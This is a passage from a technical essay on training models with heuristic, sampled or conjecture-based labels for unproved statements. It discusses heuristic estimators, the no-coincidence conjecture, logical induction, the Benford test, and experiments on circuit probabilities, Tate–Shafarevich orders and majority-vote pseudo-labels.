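Christiano and colleagues also ask how far above 0 the value of a true statement should be. At most 2ᵏ statements are k bits long. If a well-calibrated estimator gives each of them a probability below ε/2ᵏ, we should expect fewer than ε of them to be true. They therefore propose a floor of ε/2ᵏ, for some small ε. With ε = 0.01, the floor for a 100-bit statement is about 10⁻³². A true statement at that floor would have a cross-entropy loss of about 74, so a developer would want a much higher minimum for training.

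Could an estimator eventually become certain of every truth? That would require the sup-inf value of every true statement to be 1, so that some set of arguments secures the label whatever anyone adds. A diagonal argument rules this out. By a standard method of self-reference, we can construct a statement G that is equivalent to "the sup-inf value of G is below 1". If G is true, it is a truth with a value below 1. If G is false, its value is 1, and its negation is true. But the estimates for G and its negation add up to 1, so the arguments that hold G at 1 hold its negation at 0. Either way, there is a truth that the estimator never becomes certain of. (Christiano and colleagues state the argument for the inf-sup value, where the last step also requires the estimates of G to settle.)

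They know of no similar obstacle to soundness. An estimator could, for example, keep its estimate for a self-referential statement like G slightly below 1 to allow for the chance that the estimator itself is unsound. A label can therefore stay below 1 even when no one has missed an argument.

### The no-coincidence principle

The idea behind soundness is close to what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. He uses this principle to explain why mathematicians expect π to be normal. Chebyshev's bias went unexplained for decades before mathematicians traced it to the squares of primes.

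Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities of this sort now have an adequate heuristic explanation, while many strongly believed conjectures remain unproved. They expect that thorough investigation of an unexplained regularity would usually produce an explanation within months or perhaps years. This is an impression from experience and is hard to check without a formal definition of an explanation.

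The principle applies only when coincidences are much more frequent than expected by chance. Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, points out that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each should occur 1% of the time, around ten should occur by chance.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC proposes a version precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, in which each output comes from exactly one input. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect 1,024 such cases. The probability of none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

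Some circuits do have property P, but for a visible reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, and that it is short enough to check. More exactly, the conjecture is that an efficient program V exists that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
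- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But V could then succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural distributions of random circuits also consist mostly of circuits with a constant output, so the property isn't surprising.

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that equality, which means, roughly, that whenever a huge search finds nothing, there is a short proof that there was nothing to find. ARC's weaker version allows V to make mistakes, and some are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the others without any pattern. The chance that it has property P is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to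 accept all such circuits that have the property, but the only known structure in them is the untouched bits, so V will also accept many that lack it. If a developer used V to label circuits, acceptance would therefore mean only that property P is plausible for that circuit.

The conjecture appears to be open as of October 2026. The post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. In this weaker version, the 99% refers only to random circuits without property P. A commenter on the post, who refers to the principle as "our" own, does not see why the assumption should hold. The informal notes *refuting NCP* argue that the principle should hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true,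 is probably independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

### Statements that no proof can settle

A statement can be unprovable and still be easy to label. For example, the function f described earlier assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number without a pattern. The claim that more than 1% of its first N values are 1s for every N above 100 is unprovable, but its label is almost exactly 1. The label stays almost exactly 1 even when someone selects which arguments to supply. If they supply only zeros, including 50 from the first 101 values, the claim fails at N = 101 only if at most one of the other 51 values is a 1, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Selecting zeros further along has even less effect, because the typical proportion of 1s is so far above 1%.

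This label could be wrong if f has structure nobody has noticed. For example, if f(n) is the remainder when n² + n is divided by 2, every value is 0 and the claim is false, but an estimator given no arguments would still label it 1. Christiano and colleagues note that cryptographers work hard to find simple functions without exploitable structure, and that choosing a function that merely looks random rarely works. A developer who generates functions mechanically should therefore expect some of these labels to be wrong, and may never find out which.

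The consistency of ZFC has the opposite problem, since its default label is 0. Christiano and colleagues expect most sets of axioms to be inconsistent, so 0 may be a good default for axioms written down at random. It looks wrong for ZFC, which mathematicians generally trust. Christiano and colleagues consider the consistency of strong axiom systems the best candidate for a counterexample to soundness.

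One of their two arguments for raising the label starts from the fact that ZFC is consistent if all its axioms hold in some set M. It is enough for M to contain the whole numbers and be closed under a few operations, such as taking unions and power sets, so this doesn't require the infinite list of coincidences it first seems to. ZFC can build larger and larger sets that come close to this by applying the operations repeatedly, and an inaccessible cardinal would mean the process gets far enough. Christiano and colleagues have "no idea whatsoever" whether a heuristic estimator should rate such a cardinal as plausible.

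The other argument relies on a rule that ordinary proof systems cannot adopt. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" can already prove φ, so it cannot trust its own proofs in general without proving everything. A heuristic estimator might be able to raise its estimate of φ merely because an argument for φ exists, since that reason would remain open to revision. ZFC proves that every finite set of its axioms can be proved consistent in ZFC. An estimator with this rule would therefore give probability 1 to the consistency of each finite set. There are only countably many such sets, so it would also give probability 1 to all of them being consistent at once. Any contradiction in ZFC uses only finitely many axioms, so the statement that ZFC is consistent would also get a label of 1.

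The label for Con(ZFC) could therefore be 0 or 1, depending on whether the estimator accepts a single rule. A developer who doubts that an inaccessible cardinal exists, and so has no proof label to use, would do better to leave the statement out than to train on the default.

The label for Con(ZFC) has a fact to match, because either some finite proof from ZFC ends in a contradiction or none does. It is disputed whether there is also a fact to match for the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis, assuming that ZFC is consistent. Gödel still thought it was either true or false, and that new axioms might settle which. Others hold that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true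 in some and false in others.

If the continuum hypothesis has no truth value Y, as some set theorists argue, then the error Y − G of a heuristic label G is undefined, and a label of 0.5 would express uncertainty about a fact that does not exist. A developer can avoid this dispute by including the axioms in the statement. "ZFC proves the continuum hypothesis" gets a label of 0 if ZFC is consistent. "ZFC together with the axiom of constructibility proves the continuum hypothesis" gets a label of 1, because Gödel found such a proof.

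## Labels from sampling and from learned induction

A developer who has no proof of a statement can also check some cases and infer how the rest behave, for example by running a circuit on random inputs or testing a conjecture on small numbers. Christiano and colleagues call this an inductive estimate, as opposed to a deductive estimate, which follows from the definition of the object.

They explain the difference between deductive and inductive estimates with a chain of causes, in which a circuit's definition determines certain structural facts about it, and those facts determine its outputs. A deductive estimate works forwards from the definition, while an inductive estimate works backwards from the observed outputs. If those are mostly 1, some unknown fact about the circuit must be responsible, so the unseen outputs are probably mostly 1 too. They have no formal definition of the distinction,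 but they don't think it depends on randomness. If a fixed, random-looking function chose the inputs, the estimate would be deterministic but still inductive.

The same calculation can change deductive and inductive estimates by very different amounts. Suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms and an initial estimate of 0, and someone computes 1,000 random terms and finds that each equals 7. A deductive estimate rises by 7,000, because those terms are part of the sum. An inductive estimate rises to 7 × 2²⁵⁶, because the terms are also evidence about all the others. If the person had searched for terms equal to 7, the inductive estimate would be unjustified, but the deductive change would still be correct.

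### Accuracy without an explanation

Christiano and colleagues concede that seeing a circuit output 1 on 1,000 random inputs is "much more convincing" than a heuristic estimate close to 1, because sampling doesn't depend on whether someone has overlooked a key consideration. They still want the heuristic estimate because it may show why the circuit outputs 1. Sampling would give the same answer even if someone had cryptographically scrambled the circuit to hide how it works, but an efficient proof that it always outputs 1 would require unscrambling it.

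This advantage does not matter for training labels, because the loss depends only on the label's numerical value. If the target is how often a circuit outputs 1, the average of some random runs, unlike a heuristic estimate, has no systematic error, whatever the circuit's structure. Even one run per circuit is enough for a learner that cannot tell individual circuits apart, because it learns only the average label for each group of circuits that look the same to it.

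Sampling also works fairly well for thresholds. The earlier circuit outputs 1 on 33/64 of its inputs, but the heuristic estimate put this fraction on the wrong side of one half. With probability about 99.9%, most of 10,000 runs on random inputs would output 1.

Claims about every input are harder to label by sampling. A circuit that outputs 0 on 1% of its inputs has only a 0.004% chance of outputting 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, but a circuit that outputs 0 on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance. Getting 1 on all 1,000 inputs therefore justifies a label close to 1 for "the circuit outputs 1 on at least 99% of inputs", but not for "the circuit outputs 1 on every input".

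### The cost of rare events

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 with probability p. The average of n random runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is close to √(p/n) when p is small. For this to be a fraction ε of p, the number of runs has to be about

n = 1/(pε²)

If a circuit outputs 1 with probability p = 10⁻⁶, estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes 10⁸ runs, of which only about 100 would output 1. This is feasible for a fast circuit, but the developer has to repeat the sampling for each circuit they label.

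Sampling is impractical for a probability as small as p = 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish this probability from 2⁻⁵¹², since with far fewer runs every output would almost certainly be 0 in both cases. A deductive estimate can sometimes distinguish them immediately. If the output is 1 only when k intermediate bits are all 1, and these bits are unbiased and apparently unrelated, the estimate is 2⁻ᵏ. If someone then proves that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate roughly doubles.

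Whether a learner benefits depends on the target. Under squared loss, replacing a label of 2⁻²⁵⁶ with 0 makes practically no difference. The difference matters if the developer trains on logarithms, where the two targets would be −256 and −512, or on statements such as "this circuit outputs 1 with probability above 2⁻³⁰⁰". For larger probabilities, sampling is a strong alternative, although ARC conjectures that deductive methods can match it.

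Sampling may also be unable to reveal that a heuristic estimate is wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine placing 15 balls at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at the same speed in a random direction, and ask how likely it is that most of them are on the left after t seconds. If we treat the balls as independent, the estimated probability approaches 1/2 exponentially fast. But the balls might all start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, and far enough apart that they never collide, in which case they stay on the left. This possibility adds a bias of around 1/t¹⁵, which for long times is much larger than the bias we get by assuming independence. After 100 seconds it is about 10⁻³⁰. Detecting it would take around 10⁶⁰ simulations, and the error was found only through another argument.

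### Checking small numbers

A statement about all whole numbers has no fair random sample, because no probability distribution makes every whole number equally likely. A developer can check the first m cases, but then has to assume something about the rest.

The classic assumption is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the cases as tosses of a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If the first m cases all hold, the probability that the next k do too is (m + 1)/(m + k + 1). After a million successful checks, the probability is about 50% that the next million cases all hold, and 0 that all infinitely many do. To get a label above 0, the developer has to assign some initial probability to the statement holding in every case. Then m successful checks multiply the odds of that by m + 1. With an initial probability of 1%, a million successful checks raise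 the label to 99.99%.

This rule and the heuristic method fail on different statements. Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution. The conjecture is false, but checking every d up to 400,000 would turn up no solution, and the rule would then label the conjecture 99.98%. The heuristic estimate for that range is only about 1.3 solutions, so the probability of finding none is about 27%, and finding none is no reason to expect none at larger d. The heuristic label correctly stays at 0. For a³ + b³ = c³, a search up to a million also finds nothing, but in this case the rule's label of 99.99% for "there is no solution" is right and the simple heuristic label of 0 is wrong.

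With enough checks, induction should override a heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues imagine that beyond some point, p + 2 is composite for every prime p we find. For primes near 10¹², the corrected twin prime estimate gives each p + 2 a 4.8% chance of being prime, so a thousand composites in a row would have a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²². They say that inductive inference "clearly trumps" the deductive argument at some point in such a search. But a purely deductive estimate would change only for the thousand numbers checked, and the label for the twin prime conjecture would still be 1 until somebody found an argument explaining the pattern.

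### A market in unproved sentences

Checking cases labels one statement at a time, but a system given the outcomes of many statements could learn patterns that hold across them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed a theory of such learning.

"Logical Induction" begins with a flaw in ordinary probability theory, which cannot represent uncertainty about a calculation the reasoner has not yet done. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact is provable, and any statement implies a provable one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

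Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with a market. On each day n, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.50 dollars represents a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process releases theorems. For example, on day n it might release every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

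The traders are programs that place orders each day, using computation that grows at most polynomially with n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses count as possible if they occur under some assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems released so far. A logical inductor is a market that none of these traders can exploit.

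For instance, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.50 forever. Once the theorem was released, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each at no risk. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody can prove. Suppose φ costs 0.20 and ψ costs 0.30, and the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total, and they are worth at least 10 dollars as soon as "φ or ψ" is released. A logical inductor therefore has to keep the prices of unprovable sentences consistent with each other.

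Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n programs on a list of all the efficient traders into one large trader, limiting each program's budget and giving later programs less weight. It then finds prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences are true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the price. If a trader buys a sentence at a low price and sells it at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The large trader's total gain stays below 1 dollar, so it cannot exploit the market. No single efficient trader can either, because the large trader would then exploit the market too.

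### What the prices guarantee

By the convergence theorem, the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and then rising above 0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. The limit is 1 for provable sentences, 0 for disprovable ones, and strictly between 0 and 1 for those that the axioms do not settle. Selected arguments could push the labels in the earlier examples back and forth forever, so those labels are not guaranteed to converge.

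The prices also become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes a very long time to run, and let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program proves each sentence, but there may be no general proof. Still, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, however slow the program is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. The prices for outputs of 0, 1 and 2 eventually add up to about 1, even if nobody can predict the output.

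Another of their theorems concerns systematic error. Suppose any efficient rule selects infinitely many sentences from a sequence whose members the axioms prove or disprove. If the fraction of true sentences among those selected converges, their average price converges to the same value. In the long run, then, no efficiently computable feature predicts the errors in the prices. A learner would learn as well from labels with this property as from truth values, but nobody has shown that heuristic labels have it.

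These guarantees give no useful bound on when a price becomes reliable. If a program could calculate, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the price would exceed 1 − ε if the sentence were provable, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while checking whether the price was at or below 1 − ε after the calculated day for some ε. The search would find a proof if the sentence were provable, and otherwise the check would eventually find such a price, because the price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1. No program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these days for every sentence and every ε.

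A market can also have arbitrary prices on any finite number of days, such as the first million, and still be a logical inductor. A developer therefore could not tell whether today's price for the twin prime conjecture was worth using as a label. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, claims only that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning".

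### Learning to trust heuristic arguments

Christiano and colleagues remark that a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the heuristic argument for it, whereas the kind of estimator they want would do so immediately. But they expect the inductor to learn eventually to rely on such arguments, after they have predicted well.

One trader in the market calculates the Hardy–Littlewood estimate and bets on claims about the number of twin prime pairs in successive ranges. The deductive process eventually settles each claim. If the estimates are good, the trader makes money until the prices reflect them. Another trader, who uses the simplest estimate for pairs (x, x + k), would lose its bets on every odd k. The market would therefore learn which heuristic arguments work for which statements, something a heuristic estimator doesn't learn from outcomes.

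However, this trust might not extend from these claims to the conjecture itself. If the axioms cannot settle the twin prime conjecture, the logical inductor's probability for it approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. None of the theorems above guarantees that this limit is high, even if every prediction about a finite range is correct. By contrast, a heuristic estimator that accepts the argument gives the conjecture a label of 1.

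Christiano and colleagues see themselves in the inductor's position, since they are trying to formalise heuristic arguments partly because such arguments seem to predict well in practice. A developer's reason for using a heuristic label is likewise inductive, even though the label itself is deductive.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a minimal test for any method of quickly assigning probabilities to sentences. The test's nth sentence is "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". 3↑¹3 is 3³ = 27, and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑³3 is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

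All these numbers are powers of 3. A power 3ᵏ starts with 1 exactly when the fractional part of k log₁₀3 is below log₁₀2. Because log₁₀3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k increases. The proportion of powers of 3 that start with 1 is therefore log₁₀2, or about 30.1%, as Benford's law predicts. For n above 2, Garrabrant and colleagues call log₁₀2 "the only reasonable answer" for someone who has to respond quickly. A method passes the test if its outputs for these sentences approach log₁₀2 as n increases.

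This answer depends on an unproved assumption by Garrabrant and colleagues that the truth values form what they call an irreducible pattern. In such a pattern, no short, fast program can select sentences from the sequence whose truth rate differs from log₁₀2 by more than chance would allow. The assumption could be false, because a shortcut might predict some of the digits, or the sequence might contain more or fewer 1s than powers of 3 generally do.

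A program could pass by having log₁₀2 written into it, so they also set a general test that covers every irreducible pattern. Their algorithm for this test uses sentences that a time-limited proof search has already settled. For a new sentence, it considers the sentence's features that short, fast programs can recognise. A candidate probability scores badly if the sentence has some simple feature such that, within every simple class of sentences, the settled sentences with that feature are true at a rate far from the candidate. The algorithm outputs the candidate with the best score. They prove that its outputs approach the right frequency on every irreducible pattern.

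### Estimates or truth values as the target

The Benford test supports the view that a reasoner with limited computing power should aim for an estimate. If 30.1% of the sentences are true and the learner cannot tell which ones, its best output is 0.301. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al.) likewise does not require a reasoner to assign a sentence its correct value of 0 or 1 before there is a proof, since doing so "would be impossible for a deductively limited reasoner".

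A learner can also need fewer labels if they are estimates rather than truth values. By the earlier formula for proof labels, it would need 21 random truth values from this sequence to reduce its average extra squared error to 0.01. A single label of 0.301 would be enough to give it the right output, provided the assumption behind the label holds.

On the opposing view, the best output need not be the best target. As derived earlier, a learner trained on truth values it cannot predict learns to output their frequency anyway. The algorithm that passes the Benford test works this way, basing its estimates on proved and disproved sentences. Adding double negations to the front of a sentence gives the algorithm more time, and as more are added, its output approaches 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is disprovable.

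The right estimate also depends on how much the reasoner can compute. For "the first digit of 3↑²3 is a 1", 0.301 is a sensible output for a reasoner without a calculator, but one with a calculator should output 0, because the number starts with a 7. A model trained on the label 0.301 would have no incentive to do the calculation. A label of 0 would be correct for both reasoners. A developer who uses estimates has to decide how capable a reasoner to tailor them to, and may have to replace them when the model improves.

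This objection is strong when the developer can obtain plenty of representative truth values, but for 3↑³3 and beyond they can obtain none. They could train the model on the first digits of smaller powers of 3 and hope that it also outputs 0.301 for the enormous ones. This works only if the enormous powers behave like typical powers of 3, which is also the assumption behind the heuristic label.

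## Experiments that train models on estimated labels

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on heuristic labels for unproved statements. The nearest experiments replace true labels with simulated probabilities, values calculated by assuming a conjecture, a model's own most common answer, or the results of failed proof searches. Experiments on logic circuits come closest, because researchers have also measured how well assuming independence predicts the kind of quantity those models learn.

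### Networks trained on simulated circuits

In *DeepGate*, Li, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict how often each gate in a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. They extracted 10,824 circuits from four collections of benchmark designs and rewrote them using only AND and NOT gates, after which each had between 36 and 3,214 nodes. They trained on 90% of the circuits and tested on the rest.

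The label for each gate is the fraction of 1s it output when the circuit was run on up to 100,000 random inputs. These labels are very accurate inductive estimates. With 100,000 runs, a label's standard deviation is at most about 0.0016.

DeepGate stores a list of numbers for each gate and repeatedly updates it from the lists of neighbouring gates, going from the inputs to the outputs and back. After ten rounds, its predictions differed from the labels by 0.0204 on average. The best competing network, which used the same order of updates, had an average error of 0.0302, and the best network that ignored the direction of the wires had an average error of 0.1386. On five designs with 13,200 to 47,300 nodes, far larger than any in its training set, DeepGate's average error ranged from 0.0073 to 0.0389.

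Li and colleagues compared their model only with other neural networks. They never tested the simple rule that multiplies the probabilities of a gate's inputs, so we can't tell from their results how much training improved on it. That rule fails when a signal splits into branches that meet again at a later gate, as z₁ XOR z₃ did in the earlier three-bit circuit. Engineers call this reconvergence. It happens often, and Li and colleagues consider simulation "arguably the only way to obtain the actual value" where it does. They added a direct link from the gate where a signal splits to the gate where its branches meet, which reduced the average error from 0.0234 to 0.0204.

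Such a link is similar to an argument in sparse cumulant propagation, since both mark a place where independence may fail. But cumulant propagation calculates the correction from the circuit's definition, while the network has to learn it from simulated labels.

The network minimises the absolute error |y − f|, not the squared error. Its best output for a group of gates it cannot distinguish is therefore their median label instead of the average. This makes little difference with labels as accurate as these. But if each label came from a single run, and the gates in such a group output 1 in 70% of runs, the network would learn to output 1, because the median label would be 1 even though the average would be 0.7. Unsystematic errors therefore cancel reliably only if the developer also chooses a suitable loss function, such as squared loss or cross-entropy.

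Later networks changed the architecture but kept the simulated labels. *ForgeEDA* (2025), a dataset of circuit designs, defines the target as each gate's probability of outputting 1 "under random simulation". *DeepGate4* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides large circuits into overlapping pieces, so the network could be trained on circuits averaging 15,000 gates and applied to one with about 400,000. Its loss on gate probabilities was 0.043 on the ITC99 benchmark, compared with 0.049 for DeepGate2, an earlier version. *CircuitGate* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 0.0212 on ForgeEDA's circuits, compared with 0.0246 for DeepGate4. In the same comparison, the original DeepGate has an error of 0.1604, about eight times what Li and colleagues found on their own test circuits, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

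*CircuitGate* also trains with a constraint that holds however a gate's inputs are related. If the inputs to an AND gate are 1 with probabilities a and b, the output is 1 with probability between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). For a = b = 3/4, assuming independence gives 9/16, while the constraint allows anything from 1/2 to 3/4. The loss function penalises predictions outside this range, as well as NOT gates whose input and output probabilities do not add up to 1. On a related task, judging how similarly two gates behave, removing both penalties raised the average error from 0.0433 to 0.0495 on ForgeEDA and from 0.0622 to 0.0864 on ITC'99. These results suggest that provable bounds can help a model even when its labels are already good.

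### Independence as a competing predictor

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, compares independence estimates with exact probabilities on c17, a standard test circuit with five inputs and six NAND gates. (A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1.) The circuit has only 32 possible inputs, so Thornton could run them all. The estimates are exact at four of the gates. The other two gates, where branches meet, each output 1 on 18 of the 32 inputs, but their estimates correspond to 17 and 19.5.

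Thornton notes that no single calibration constant could correct both estimates, since one is too low and the other too high. He takes this as a reason to measure the probabilities by simulation. But the direction of each error follows from the wiring. At the first gate, setting the shared signal to 0 makes one incoming signal certain to be 1 and the other less likely to be 1. The two are therefore both 1 less often than independent signals would be, and the NAND gate outputs 1 more often than estimated. At the second gate, the shared signal makes both incoming signals more likely to be 1 or both less likely, so they are both 1 more often than independent signals would be, and the gate outputs 1 less often than estimated.

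The errors are therefore systematic for any learner that can trace these connections. *CircuitGate* provides a feature that helps with this. For each gate, it compares the number of shared inputs that reach both sides with the same parity of inversions (both even or both odd) to the number that reach them with different parity. A network with this feature could predict much of the error in an independence estimate. According to the earlier squared-loss formula, training on such estimates would therefore reduce its accuracy more than that of a network without the feature.

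A larger comparison comes from Zhang, Ren and Khailany, in *GRANNITE*, who trained a network to predict how often each gate's output switches between 0 and 1, which largely determines how much power a chip uses. They took the labels from detailed simulations. Their baseline was a standard method that propagates probabilities gate by gate and ignores the correlations due to reconvergence. With 26 circuits available, they trained on 25, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every circuit. The errors in estimated average power were as follows:

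| Circuit | Gates | Gate-by-gate propagation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point adder | 774 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Fixed-point multiplier | 1,410 | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| Floating-point adder | 961 | 51.5% | 4.0% |
| Floating-point multiplier | 2,005 | 157.1% | 1.9% |
| Network router | 10,330 | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Processor core | 56,243 | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 20 small arithmetic and logic units | about 1,000 each | 3.3% | 1.0% |

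The network's average error over the seven rows is 5.3%, compared with 31.4% for propagation. However, propagation is more accurate in four of the rows. Nearly all of its error comes from the two floating-point circuits, where it greatly overestimates power. Without those two rows, its average error would be 2.3%, compared with 6.2% for the network.

This is similar to number theory, where simple estimates often do well but can fail badly when they leave out some structure. It doesn't directly measure how good the labels for individual gates would be, because power is a sum over all the gates and their errors can partly cancel. The propagation method also started from simulated switching rates for the registers (the parts that store bits), so it had to estimate rates only for the logic between them.

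### Labels that assume a conjecture

Number theorists have trained models on quantities they can calculate only by assuming a conjecture. One example is the order, or size, of an elliptic curve's Tate–Shafarevich group. Roughly, this group measures how often equations related to the curve have no rational solution even though they pass every test based on real numbers and remainders. Nobody has proved that the group is always finite, and there is no effective general method for computing it.

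The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture offers an indirect route. The strong version, as *Machine Learning meets Number Theory* (2019) states it, relates the order of the group to the curve's L-function, which encodes how many solutions the curve has modulo each prime. Solving that equation for the order gives

order = (L⁽ʳ⁾(1)/r!) × T²/(Ω × R × C)

Here r is the curve's rank, L⁽ʳ⁾(1) is the r-th derivative of the L-function at 1, T is the number of rational points of finite order, and Ω, R and C are other quantities attached to the curve. The result is called the analytic order. *Machine-Learning Arithmetic Curves* (2020) explains that the LMFDB, a public database of L-functions and related objects, records this value, which equals the true order only if the conjecture holds.

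In *Machine Learning Approaches to the Shafarevich-Tate Group of Elliptic Curves*, Babei, Banwait and colleagues (2024) trained models on curves from this database to predict the group's order. *Machine-Learning Arithmetic Curves* describes a narrower task, in which a classifier predicts whether the order is 4 or 9 from 500 coefficients of a curve's L-function.

If the test labels also come from the formula, a high score shows only that the model can reproduce the formula's results. If the conjecture is false for some curves, the analytic order would still be graded as correct for them, and the true order would be graded as wrong. Testing a model on held-out heuristic labels would have the same weakness.

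The analytic order can be partly checked, because the group's order must be a perfect square if the group is finite, and the formula does not assume this. A value of 6 would therefore reveal a problem, but a value of 36 in place of 9 would not. Heuristic labels can be partly checked in a similar way, because probabilities cannot be negative. This check exposed the error in the example with three correlated statements.

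These labels do not rely on a presumption of independence. If the conjecture is true, they are correct up to rounding, so they do not have the kind of uncertainty expressed by a heuristic label of 0.63. They are closer to a label for Con(ZFC) based on a proof that uses an extra axiom.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Language models can also train on questions without known answers by using their own answers as labels. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers that earned a reward more likely. *TTVS* (2026), which builds on this method, writes the reward for the i-th answer aᵢ as

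rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y\*, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise

where y\* is the majority answer. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can become more accurate than the majority vote that supplied its labels, and that the results come close to those of training on the same questions with the correct answers.

One possible reason a model can outperform its own labels is that a wrong label still produces many correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and a model's ten answers are 12 three times, 15 twice and five other numbers once each. The label is the most common answer, 12, so the rule wrongly rewards three answers and wrongly gives two a reward of 0. The other five also get 0, just as they would with the correct label. This advantage disappears for a statement that is either true or false, because a wrong label then makes every reward wrong.

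Later papers emphasise the risks. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that the method depends heavily on how reliable the labels are, and examines questions with several correct answers, where the rule rewards only the most common one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the majority is weak. It proposes accepting a label only if the answers agree strongly, and using negative labels to rule out some of the other answers.

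*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in majority-vote labels into the variation from sampling a finite number of answers and the bias that remains if the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 85% of the time with 25 answers and 98% with 101. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, these figures fall to about 15% and 2%. Extra votes therefore make the label less reliable on questions the model usually gets wrong.

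Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, so they focus on the variation. The bias and the variation correspond to b² and s²/n in the earlier formula. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is unreliable. It matched or outperformed the strongest earlier version in 24 of 30 tests, which covered five models and six sets of mathematical and general-knowledge questions.

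Majority voting also discards uncertainty. Suppose 63% of the statements in some class are true and the model, unable to tell which, answers "true" 63% of the time. With enough votes, the label is almost always 1 (true), so the model earns the most reward by answering "true" every time. Reading that answer as a probability of 1 instead of 0.63 adds 0.37², or about 0.14, to the expected squared loss. A heuristic label of 0.63 would avoid this added loss.

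The bias in majority labels is hard to remove because the labels come from the model itself and repeat its mistakes. Heuristic labels come from a statement's definition, so the model may not share their errors. Because the two kinds of labels may fail in different ways, the gains that *TTRL* reports are weak evidence that heuristic labels would work.

### What provers do with unsettled statements

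Automated theorem provers often run out of time before settling a statement, and developers have to decide how to treat these failures in training. *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (2021) describes a network that estimates whether TacticToe, a prover for the HOL4 proof system, can prove a given goal. The network was trained on goals from TacticToe's searches because finished proofs contained no negative examples. Each goal was labeled 1 if TacticToe proved it and 0 otherwise.

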